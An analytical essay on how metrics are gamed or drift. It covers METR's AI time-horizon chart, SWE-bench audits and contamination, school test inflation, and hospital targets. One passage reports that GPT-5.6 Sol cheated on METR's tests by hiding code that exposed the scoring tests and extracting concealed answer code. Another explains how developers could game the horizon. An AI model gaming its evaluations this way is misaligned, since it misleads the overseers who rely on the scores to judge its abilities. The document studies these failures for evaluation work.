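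The best-documented use of the time horizon in a decision about risk is METR's own review of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement based on several pieces of evidence, including an estimated horizon of 162 minutes (with a range of 75 to 350) and the absence of risky changes to the model's design or training.

None of these uses sets a number of hours at which an investor must buy or a developer must hold a model back, so the horizon isn't yet a decision rule in the strict sense. The worry is that people draw conclusions from it that it can't support.

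### Running out of long tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks, and only 14 of them would take a person eight hours or more. One critic counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which the best models were improving during 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60 per cent of the time on tasks of one to two hours, yet its horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all the tasks of two to four hours. There seem to have been only six of those, mostly hacking exercises.

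METR revised its task suite in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which left 228 in all. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose to 31, but METR had human timings for only five of them.

| Model | Original horizon, minutes (95% interval) | Revised horizon, minutes (95% interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
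| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

The new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error, but older models moved down and newer ones up, which made progress look faster. The doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, raising the horizon's implied growth over a year from about tenfold to about seventeenfold. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, which implies less than fourfold growth a year. A forecaster's choice of starting year therefore affects the projection more than the revision did.

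In February METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours, as Aigazine reported. On March 3 METR corrected its software, which had mistakenly included an extra penalty term that kept it from finding the curve that best fitted the results. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and left Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. This was a large change to a headline number, but it was much smaller than the width of the original interval.

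METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the expanded suite "nearly saturated". In April, Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) suggested that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

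In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In some submissions the model hid code that would reveal the tests METR planned to score it with. On another task it extracted concealed source code that described the expected answer.

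| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

Marking a cheating attempt as a failure may underrate the model, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Marking it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The highest estimate from these scoring rules is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

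METR said that none of the three was a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR was right to use other evidence when its own measurements were unreliable, and doing so showed that it wasn't bound by its own chart. But the trend is weak evidence here, because one purpose of testing a new model is to find out whether it has departed from the trend.

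The cheating was gaming in the broad sense, since it could raise the score without a matching increase in ability, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was trying to do well on METR's chart. Under METR's usual rule, cheating lowers the score, and METR thinks its prompts and task wording may have affected how often the model cheated.

### The November update

METR released a longer task suite on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* to evaluate public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes new tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended.

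Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse where the work called for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said much more work was needed.

METR had already begun to rely on other evidence in its risk reviews. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5's abilities on five tasks, including one on conceptual arguments and a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly.

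### How good are the human times?

Witkin objects mainly to how METR measured human completion times, a problem that a longer suite doesn't fix by itself. For the 97 tasks that the original suite took from HCAST, its largest source, METR had 286 successful human attempts, or about three per task. It recruited people mainly through its staff's professional networks and paid them by the hour, so a slow worker could earn more. METR also offered bonuses for speed, but Witkin argues that most people had little chance of getting one. On a few problems from METR's own software, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR had paid. Witkin concludes that the human times, and so the horizons, are much too long, and that "the METR graph cannot be saved".

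The usual defence is that such errors don't affect the trend. If every task time is three times too long, so is every horizon, and the doubling time stays the same. Witkin replies that the errors probably grow with the length of the task, because expertise saves little time on a one-minute task and a lot on a long one.

He is right that this would matter, but how much depends on the period measured. Suppose tasks that METR times at one hour really take half an hour, and tasks it times at 16 hours really take two. Growth from one hour to 16 would then look like four doublings but really be two, so progress over that stretch would be half as fast as it looks. But METR's tasks cover a range of about 10,000 to one, or roughly 13 doublings. If the error were confined to the top of that range, removing two doublings would lengthen the long-run doubling time by less than a fifth.

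*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, tested part of this dispute by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results, which METR hadn't done. The intervals for individual models widened by only 14 per cent, far less than Witkin expected, and the doubling times moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a consistent error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. Leaving them out therefore makes horizons too short, which is the opposite of the bias Witkin describes.

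ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. The note for METR raises a similar concern about recent growth, because most of the longest tasks have no human timings. Its author still stands by the long-run trend, and says it hardly matters whether a model is 10 or 20 per cent ahead of the previous best. On this evidence he is right about both, and Witkin's verdict on the whole graph is too harsh.

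### The gap with real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports something closer to an audit measure, an estimate of how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours.

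Naam uses data of this kind from OpenAI and Google to argue that charts like METR's are badly misleading. He puts the real 80 per cent horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after some adjustments, and 9 minutes for Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, but they are extrapolated from a separate index of AI ability, not measured by METR. Part of the gap also comes from whose time is counted, because METR times people who are new to a task. If OpenAI's staff are 5 to 18 times faster than such people, as METR's engineers were, the 33-fold gap shrinks to roughly two- to sevenfold.

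Naam also argues that real progress is much slower than the forecasts, but that depends on which success rate is used. Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's two bands of tasks, using each band's logarithmic midpoint as its length, gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling roughly every five months, close to METR's recent trend. The 80 per cent horizon barely grew, from about 13 minutes to 16. The two horizons grew at different rates because OpenAI's agents improved most on longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. Two bands are very little data, and the 80 per cent figures lie outside both. Even so, the 80 per cent horizon matters more to an investor interested in work that needs no checking.

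None of this establishes drift, because METR had already found in its original paper that models did worse on messier tasks. Much of the gap therefore existed before many people relied on the chart.

### Is anyone aiming at the number?

A company could game the horizon. METR has published descriptions of many of its tasks, and a company could buy or generate training material that resembles them. With so few tasks in the range that matters, one or two extra successes would noticeably raise the result. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 groups of related tasks that METR took from HCAST. Of those 35, eleven had public solutions and another ten had only public tasks. He calls this almost two thirds, but it is 60 per cent, and the ten without public solutions are a much smaller problem.

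Laboratories could game the plot, but that isn't evidence that they have. The critic who explained how to do it doesn't accuse them of it, and says they probably have other reasons to train on such tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies have explicitly tried to improve and where software can easily check the answers. Developers are focusing on work that is easy to score, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts, and this raises the time horizons METR measures because its tasks are of the same kind. Developers would probably do this even if the chart didn't exist, since customers pay for coding.

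Another critic, who contributed a task to METR's suite, makes the stronger accusation that laboratories try to score higher on the chart, though he offers no evidence for it. He compares the chart to Moore's law, a prediction about computer chips that became a schedule for the industry. His broader complaint, which could be true even if every measurement were accurate, is that the chart helps investors and AI companies more than the public, and so may speed up the development it was meant to warn about.

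A METR researcher, speaking personally, answered a similar worry by arguing that the time-horizon chart had little effect on companies' plans. If it were driving them, the researcher said, companies would ask METR how to make their models more agentic, large customers would choose suppliers by time horizon, and leaked or public roadmaps would set targets such as 16 hours by a given quarter. The researcher had seen none of these signs. METR had also tried to discourage competition by publishing no leaderboard, keeping many tasks private and not colouring the models by company. Someone who appeared to work at a leading laboratory said his company did care about long tasks and AI research, but not because of METR's benchmark.

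Both have an interest in the answer, and METR wouldn't necessarily see a private roadmap, but the dates support them. METR had already noted signs of faster growth from 2024 in its original paper, so at least some of the acceleration began before laboratories had its chart to optimise for. So far, there is evidence that the metric is overused and that its task suite ran out of hard tasks, but not that laboratories are optimising against the metric.

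METR could test for contamination or targeted training more directly than its critics can, because it has both public and private tasks. If models released since March 2025 had improved much more on the public tasks than on private ones of similar length and type, one or both would be the likely reason.

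## What happens when a metric is kept unchanged?

The main reason to keep a metric unchanged is to avoid misleading comparisons. When METR introduced a new task suite in January 2026, GPT-5's measured time horizon rose by 55 per cent, although the model hadn't changed. Anyone who compared GPT-5's old figure with a newer model's score on the new suite would have overestimated the progress between the two models.

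### The case for freezing

American states test their pupils every year and often change the test. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) checked whether state results between 2009 and 2024 could be compared across the gap between national tests, usually two years. About 64 per cent could. For 2013 to 2015, when many states adopted new tests, the figure was 17 per cent, so most parents and legislators couldn't tell from their state's test whether its pupils had improved.

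Keeping a metric unchanged also lets people plan. In January 1998, reviewers of Kentucky's school tests wrote that they would be "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions" unless the state changed the system. Education Week (1998) reported that teachers promised money for better results would have to wait at least two more years for it, and that some educators feared the programme would lose credibility and momentum.

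A third advantage is that the people being measured can't rewrite a frozen metric to suit themselves. The threshold for automated AI research that Anthropic adopted in 2026 may well be better than its old one, but outsiders have to take the company's motives for the change partly on trust.

The drawback of a stable metric is that everyone has time to learn it, as carmakers did with emissions tests. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from schools, because researchers can give the same pupils a second test.

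### The old test, four years later

A large, poor urban school district in the United States used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986, then switched to another. It published each school's results, and people there regarded the stakes as high. In 1990, Koretz, Linn and colleagues gave the old test to 840 third-graders in 36 schools (*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, 1991).

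The table shows the median school's results in grade equivalents. A typical American third-grader tested in the seventh month of the school year scores 3.7, and each 0.1 is a month of schooling.

| | Old test, 1986 | New test, 1987 | New test, 1990 | Old test again, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when the district changed tests, and had recovered by 1990. But on the old test, the pupils of 1990 scored four months below the pupils of 1986. The published results showed a full recovery because the district's pupils had become better at the new test, even though they were now worse at the old one.

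The gap between the two tests in 1990 was larger than the table suggests, because the old test compared pupils with an earlier and weaker national sample. With similar samples, the median school was about six months lower on the old test. Five of the 36 schools were at least a year lower, and one was more than three years lower.

Reading scores barely recovered after the change, and in 1990 the median school did about equally well on both tests. High stakes evidently don't always inflate scores at the same rate, and Koretz and colleagues call their reading evidence less consistent.

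The decline probably wasn't caused by pupils trying less hard on a test that didn't count. The researchers gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of the district's current test, with different questions of the same kind, and their scores were within a month of their official ones, though some extra practice could have hidden a small effect. Changes in the district's population don't explain the decline either, since the share of minority pupils in the sampled schools hardly changed on average.

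Pupils did equally well on the parallel form, whose questions they hadn't seen, so they can't just have memorised answers. They had learned to handle that style of test, so replacing the questions with similar ones would not have exposed the problem. On a test with the same content but different kinds of question, pupils scored 15 percentile points lower in mathematics and 7 lower in reading, even after an adjustment for the harder format.

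*Assessments and Accountability* (Linn, 2000) describes how scores fall when a state or district changes its test, then climb again as schools get used to the new one. This sawtooth pattern alone is weak evidence of score inflation, because newer tests usually have tougher national norms, which explains some of the fall, and part of the climb could be real learning. A second test is needed to tell real learning from inflation.

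*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, objects that the 1991 study did not name the district or the tests. This is a real weakness because nobody else can check the result. Koretz and colleagues had promised confidentiality to get any district to take part, and one of their main sites still withdrew weeks before the testing because of the political risk. Later studies avoided the problem by using public data.

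### Kentucky and Texas against the national test

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a federal test given to a sample of pupils. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, and no school or pupil receives a score, so teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it. This makes it well suited to auditing state tests.

Kentucky began rewarding and penalising schools for their results in the 1990s. By late 1997 it was reporting gains in every subject at every level of schooling, according to *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997). RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information* (Koretz and Barron) examined how much of the state's reported improvement was real. It compared gains on the state test with gains on NAEP, a national test, using standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores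 vary. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test but showed no improvement on NAEP. In mathematics, the state gains were around four times the NAEP gains.

Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) surveyed Kentucky teachers for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*. The teachers credited their schools' early score gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

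In Texas, pupils had to pass the state test to finish high school, and the results affected how the state judged teachers and principals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared results on the state test with those on NAEP, a national test. Fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test between 1994 and 1998, depending on the racial group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, about as much as in the rest of the country.

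Texan pupils did better in fourth-grade mathematics, gaining 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP between 1992 and 1996, well above the national improvement. Their scores on the state test rose even more, although over a slightly different period. The state scores therefore exaggerated a real improvement in mathematics, while in reading they suggested a Texan success that NAEP results didn't confirm.

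The gap between white and black pupils shrank substantially on the state test but widened slightly on NAEP. By 1998, the gap on the state test was about half the size of the gap on NAEP. Klein and colleagues suspected that schools with many poor and minority pupils spent more time on test preparation. Some stronger pupils had also reached the top of the state test's scale, which would narrow the gap artificially.

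Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Pupils' scores on the state mathematics test correlated at 0.46 with their scores on another mathematics test. But school averages on those two tests were almost uncorrelated (0.02), whereas school averages on the three outside tests correlated with one another at 0.71 to 0.88. The state test still helped to identify strong pupils but apparently not strong schools, even though the state was using it to judge schools. With only 20 schools, though, the true value of the 0.02 correlation could be as high as 0.45, and the schools weren't a representative sample.

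### How good is the check?

NAEP has its own weaknesses. Its content differs from what any one state teaches, so a school could improve at its own curriculum without improving much on the test. Pupils may also try less hard on NAEP, though this should affect the trend only if their effort changes over time.

Scores also depend on who takes the test. Kentucky's NAEP reading results improved in 1998, but a critic pointed out that schools had left some pupils out. The federal statistics agency hired a researcher to estimate how those pupils would have scored. Education Week (1999) reported that he considered his estimates as close as anyone could get, while the critic said they were too high for pupils with disabilities. Texas schools were also excluding more pupils with disabilities, which may have inflated even the state's modest NAEP gains.

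Reardon and colleagues made a much broader comparison, covering 628 pairs of state and NAEP trends from 2009 to 2024, excluding the pandemic. State scores rose faster than NAEP scores by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. An earlier study of 26 states found a difference of 0.08 between 2003 and 2005. In Texas reading scores, the difference was at least 0.09. The usual inflation is therefore milder than the famous cases suggest, if it is inflation at all, since some of the difference could come from real progress on material that NAEP doesn't cover. Over ten years, the difference would still add up to 0.25 standard deviations, about as much as small classes raised pupils' reading scores in a well-known Tennessee experiment.

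The same study found that NAEP is a noisy check on any one state. Since 2015, only about 38 per cent of the variation in measured two-year NAEP changes has been real, because each result comes from about 1,750 pupils. The measured change is typically off by 0.046 standard deviations. Using the change on the state's own test to estimate the true NAEP change gives a larger error, 0.087. But subtracting the average bias and shrinking the result towards the national average reduces that error to 0.025, which is smaller than NAEP's own.

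Most of this improvement comes from the shrinking rather than from the inflated test. True NAEP changes differ so little between states that guessing the national average for every state would give an error of only about 0.032. The state scores still add something. A metric with a known bias can be worth keeping as long as somebody maintains an independent measure to estimate that bias from.

NAEP also shows that keeping a metric unchanged can work well. Its managers avoid changes that would prevent comparison with earlier results, and it has stayed useful for decades, probably because so little depends on it.

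### Cheating in Chicago

Teachers can also raise scores by changing pupils' answers. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt studied how often this happened in Chicago, using more than 40,000 classroom-years of test data from grades three to seven between 1993 and 2000. They looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose answer sheets had suspicious patterns, such as many pupils giving the same run of answers to hard questions. These two signs should be nearly unrelated in honest classes, but far more classes showed both than chance would produce. From the excess, they estimated that cheating occurred in 3.4 to 5.6 per cent of classrooms each year.

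The real rate of cheating may be higher. When Jacob and Levitt simulated cheating by altering six answers for half of a class, their method detected it less than 60 per cent of the time. The method wrongly flagged a good teacher who produced the same gain honestly only 2 per cent of the time.

They checked their method in 2002, when the city retested more than 100 classrooms under controlled conditions a few weeks after the official test. A typical class gains about 14 points a year in reading.

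| Type of classroom | Reading gain on the official test | Gain after the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely cheating | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Randomly chosen (reading and mathematics) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The suspected classes lost their whole advantage, but the classes with large, apparently honest gains kept theirs, so some of the high scores in a high-stakes system were real.

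Cheating increased where low scores carried penalties. In 1996 Chicago began putting schools with low reading scores on probation, and it soon stopped promoting weak pupils automatically. Each policy raised the rate of cheating on a given test by roughly half a percentage point in low-achieving classes, compared with a baseline of 1.1 per cent across all classes. The rate did not change significantly in high-achieving classes, which were at little risk of either penalty.

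Even so, cheating probably explains little of the inflation found elsewhere. If 5 per cent of classes gained an extra 16 points, the district's average would rise by 0.8 points, or about half a month of schooling. In the 1991 study, mathematics scores on the tests differed by six months of schooling, and results on the parallel form suggest that ordinary preparation caused the gap.

Changing the questions wouldn't have helped much in Chicago, where reusing an old version of the test had no significant effect on the cheating that Jacob and Levitt detected. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50 per cent more likely to cheat, which suggests that having someone else give the test would be a simpler remedy and would leave the metric unchanged.

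### Waiting times in English hospitals

From 2001 the government gave hospitals and ambulance services in England public star ratings that depended heavily on a few targets, many of them for waiting times. Managers of badly rated organisations could lose their jobs, and critics called the system "targets and terror".

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) presents evidence that ambulance services and emergency departments gamed their targets. Ambulance services were supposed to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third had altered some recorded times to meet the limit. Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours of arrival, and some left patients waiting in ambulances outside to delay the start of the four hours.

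The reported share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to about 5 per cent by the spring of 2004. Bevan and Hood could not establish how much of the reported improvement across the health service was real, because the government had not arranged a proper audit of the figures.

Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which had a very similar health service but didn't adopt the same penalties. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008) found that the share of patients waiting a long time for planned treatment fell in England relative to Scotland. Both published and unpublished data showed this relative fall, though its size differed. A 2010 follow-up, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, found no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored work or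 discharged patients in worse health. Scotland isn't a perfect comparison, since England was also spending more on its hospitals, so the later study also compared English hospitals under different amounts of pressure.

The four-hour emergency target is even stronger evidence that a metric can distort behaviour and still do good. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), found that unusually many patients left emergency departments just before the limit. They used the rest of the distribution of waiting times to estimate how long these patients would otherwise have waited, and compared their outcomes with those expected without the target. The target shortened the affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more people to hospital, in some cases probably to stop the clock. Yet deaths among the affected patients fell by about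 14 per cent, and the evidence suggested that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, were responsible. The exact figure is uncertain because it depends on how accurately the researchers estimated what would have happened without the target.

Gaming and improvement can happen together. Suppose that 230 of every 1,000 emergency patients used to wait too long, and that the hospital now reports only 50. If false records account for 60 of the 180-patient drop, 110 patients still wait too long. The reported figure is misleading, since the true number is more than twice as high, but patients are still better off because fewer than half as many wait too long as before.

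Waiting times held up better as a metric than school tests because a shorter wait is most of what the target was meant to achieve, and often the easiest way to record one was to treat somebody sooner. A school test samples only a small part of what pupils should know, so a teacher can raise scores without improving the rest of their knowledge. Waits in English hospitals were also long enough at the start to leave plenty of room for real improvement.

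The hospital evidence only partly shows the effects of keeping a metric unchanged, because ministers kept measuring waiting times but repeatedly tightened the limit for planned treatment and changed the share of emergency patients who had to be seen within four hours. The studies also mainly cover the first years of the system, so they can't show what happens when a target stays in place for decades.

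### Test sets that researchers reused for years

When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test in 2019, image-recognition models ranked in almost the same order as on the original. Machine-learning researchers had good reason to expect trouble from unchanged tests, because thousands of them had developed methods by checking their scores against the same few sets of pictures, and those methods might have worked only on those pictures. The study also rebuilt CIFAR-10, a simpler test with ten kinds of object, and models scored 3 to 15 points lower on the new version.

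The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new pictures. Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one, and for ImageNet about 1.1. If researchers had tuned their methods to the old pictures, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had seen the most past scores. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder and that reusing the old tests had done little damage.

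Roelofs and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), reached a similar conclusion from more than 100 contests on the website Kaggle. Contestants can submit many entries and see how each scores on part of the test data, but the final ranking uses another part, which stays hidden until the end. If contestants had been fitting their entries to the first part, their scores should have dropped sharply on the hidden part, but most contests showed little sign of this.

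One reason is that a score alone reveals very little about the test. Suppose 1,000 equally good models each classify 10,000 pictures with a true accuracy of 75 per cent, and their errors are independent. Luck will raise the best score only about 1.4 points above the true accuracy. School results fared worse partly because teachers knew the questions or their style, whereas a contestant who sees only a score has almost no information for tailoring a model to the test.

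Large language models have removed much of that protection. The image models of the 2010s learned from a fixed set of pictures, and researchers kept the test pictures out of it. That separation is hard to keep when models are trained on web text, and an unchanged public test gets easier to memorise as copies of it spread.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested for contamination, where models have seen test problems in training, using about 1,200 new problems written to match GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the most advanced ones showed little difference. Models that were better at reproducing the text of the old problems also tended to lose more. Contamination therefore raised some models' scores more than others, which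 distorts rankings more than an equal effect on every model would.

The new problems were designed to resemble the old ones, like the parallel form in the 1991 school study. They can expose a model that has memorised answers, but not one whose developer has trained it heavily on that style of problem. An evaluator would need to test the same ability in a different form to detect score inflation from that training.

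### A number written into law

A metric can also become less suitable without anyone gaming it. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", such as evaluating the models and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" needed for this classification if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic.

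A common rule of thumb is that training compute equals six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, the small pieces of text a model learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would use about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and exceed the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text would use about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and fall below it. A developer can do this calculation before training begins, so it knows which rules will apply. It could stay just below the threshold, but the model would usually be less capable.

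Developers keep learning to do more with the same computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued for two years, a developer could match a model that once needed 10^25 FLOP with about 1.25 × 10^24, and the presumption wouldn't cover the newer model. This is drift rather than a Goodhart-style failure, because it would happen even if no law used the number.

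Whether the threshold should go up or down depends on its purpose. If a certain level of ability is dangerous whoever has it, more efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. As those models use more computing power, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP falls further behind them, which is a reason to raise the threshold.

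Under the Act, the European Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a set period. The Commission must take account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It doesn't appear to have changed the number, and its July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models still used 10^25.

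The Commission can also make exceptions without changing the threshold. A developer whose model is above the threshold may argue that it doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing one based on other evidence, such as its benchmark results and number of users. These powers make it less dangerous to leave the threshold unchanged, provided the Commission looks for capable models below it.

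## What happens when a metric is revised or replaced?

Revising a metric can fix its known faults, but it may introduce new ones, and nobody can compare the new scores directly with the old. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark for AI models, has gone through this cycle twice since 2024. European car tests and bank capital rules changed more slowly, so researchers have more evidence of what happened afterwards.

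### How SWE-bench grades a task

Each SWE-bench task is a real problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and that the project's programmers later fixed. A model gets the text of the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Software then runs two groups of tests, which the model never sees. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved. The second group passes on the old code and should still pass, which checks that the fix hasn't broken anything else. A task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes, and the model's score is the share of tasks it solves.

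The programmers wrote these tests to check only their own fix. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user reported that the software ignored a certain setting. Almost any sensible fix a model wrote would fail, because the tests required the software to issue a warning in the exact words the programmers had settled on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

OpenAI had a particular reason to worry about this because its Preparedness Framework used SWE-bench as one of several measures of whether a model could act autonomously at the "Medium" level of risk, and a test that underrates a model gives false reassurance about its dangers. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers assigned to each. OpenAI dropped any task in which at least one reviewer saw a serious fault, which removed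 68.3 per cent of them. OpenAI and the benchmark's original creators selected 500 of the rest to form SWE-bench Verified.

The best score for OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16 per cent on the original test to 33.2 per cent on Verified, although the model was the same. Verified had a smaller share of long tasks, which may explain part of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as they should if the reviewers had removed impossible ones. OpenAI published both figures, so readers could see how much the revision had added.

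### Faulty tests and leaked answers

Verified became a standard score in launch announcements. In the six months to February 2026, the best result rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In about 49 of these, the tests required details that the problem description didn't mention, such as a particular function name. In about 26 others, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

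The fault rate for all 500 problems is probably lower, because OpenAI audited only those its model tended to fail. But the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16 per cent of the set. A model that solved every other problem and never passed a faulty one would score about 84 per cent, and the best models were already close to that. Auditing only problems the model tended to fail would also have missed most tests that accept wrong answers.

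OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, had hidden tests that required a parameter the description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. All three could reproduce details of some original fixes or task descriptions, and Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model remembered or how much this raised its score.

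The tests that rejected correct fixes lowered scores, but they were errors in the original measurement rather than drift. Contamination raises scores, and it tends to get worse as new models train on more copies of the answers. Only contamination fits Goodhart's law, and only to the extent that the benchmark's importance caused it. This could happen if a developer deliberately trained a model on the answers, or if people discussed a popular benchmark so much that its answers spread across the web. But these tasks came from well-known projects whose code the models would probably have learned from anyway, and OpenAI offered no evidence that anyone had trained on them to raise a score.

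The two faults can also combine to distort a ranking. Suppose 418 of the 500 problems are sound, and a model can pass the other 82 only from memory. A model that solves 90 per cent of the sound problems and has memorised none of the others scores 75 per cent. A weaker model that solves 85 per cent of the sound problems but has memorised 31 of the others scores 77 per cent. As models get better at the sound problems, their ranking depends more on memory.

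OpenAI both audited this benchmark and competed on it. Claude Opus 4.5 held the top score when OpenAI advised everyone to stop reporting results on Verified. This doesn't make the audit wrong. OpenAI had helped create the test, and it published examples that others could check, as well as evidence against its own model. But a company chooses when to audit a benchmark, and it has less reason to do so while it is winning.

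### Five months with SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which had longer and more realistic tasks. The company had checked Pro for contamination and found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. But the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026.

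OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains the decision. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents under a researcher's supervision classed 200 of them as broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and by their verdicts 249 were broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

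Many of the faults were the same as before, because Pro also took its tasks and tests from the history of existing software. The new tasks reduced contamination, but this method again produced faulty tests. OpenAI had evidently not audited the tasks this closely before recommending them.

Pro's faults could also raise scores, because some tests checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass. This was the main problem in 4.1 per cent of tasks by the agents' count and 9.4 per cent by the engineers'. The top score of 80.3 per cent suggests that models did pass many broken tasks. If the engineers were right that only 65.9 per cent of tasks were sound, the top model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14 per cent of the benchmark. Weak tests probably don't account for all of these. Models may also have guessed hidden requirements or remembered the code, or the engineers may have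 been too strict.

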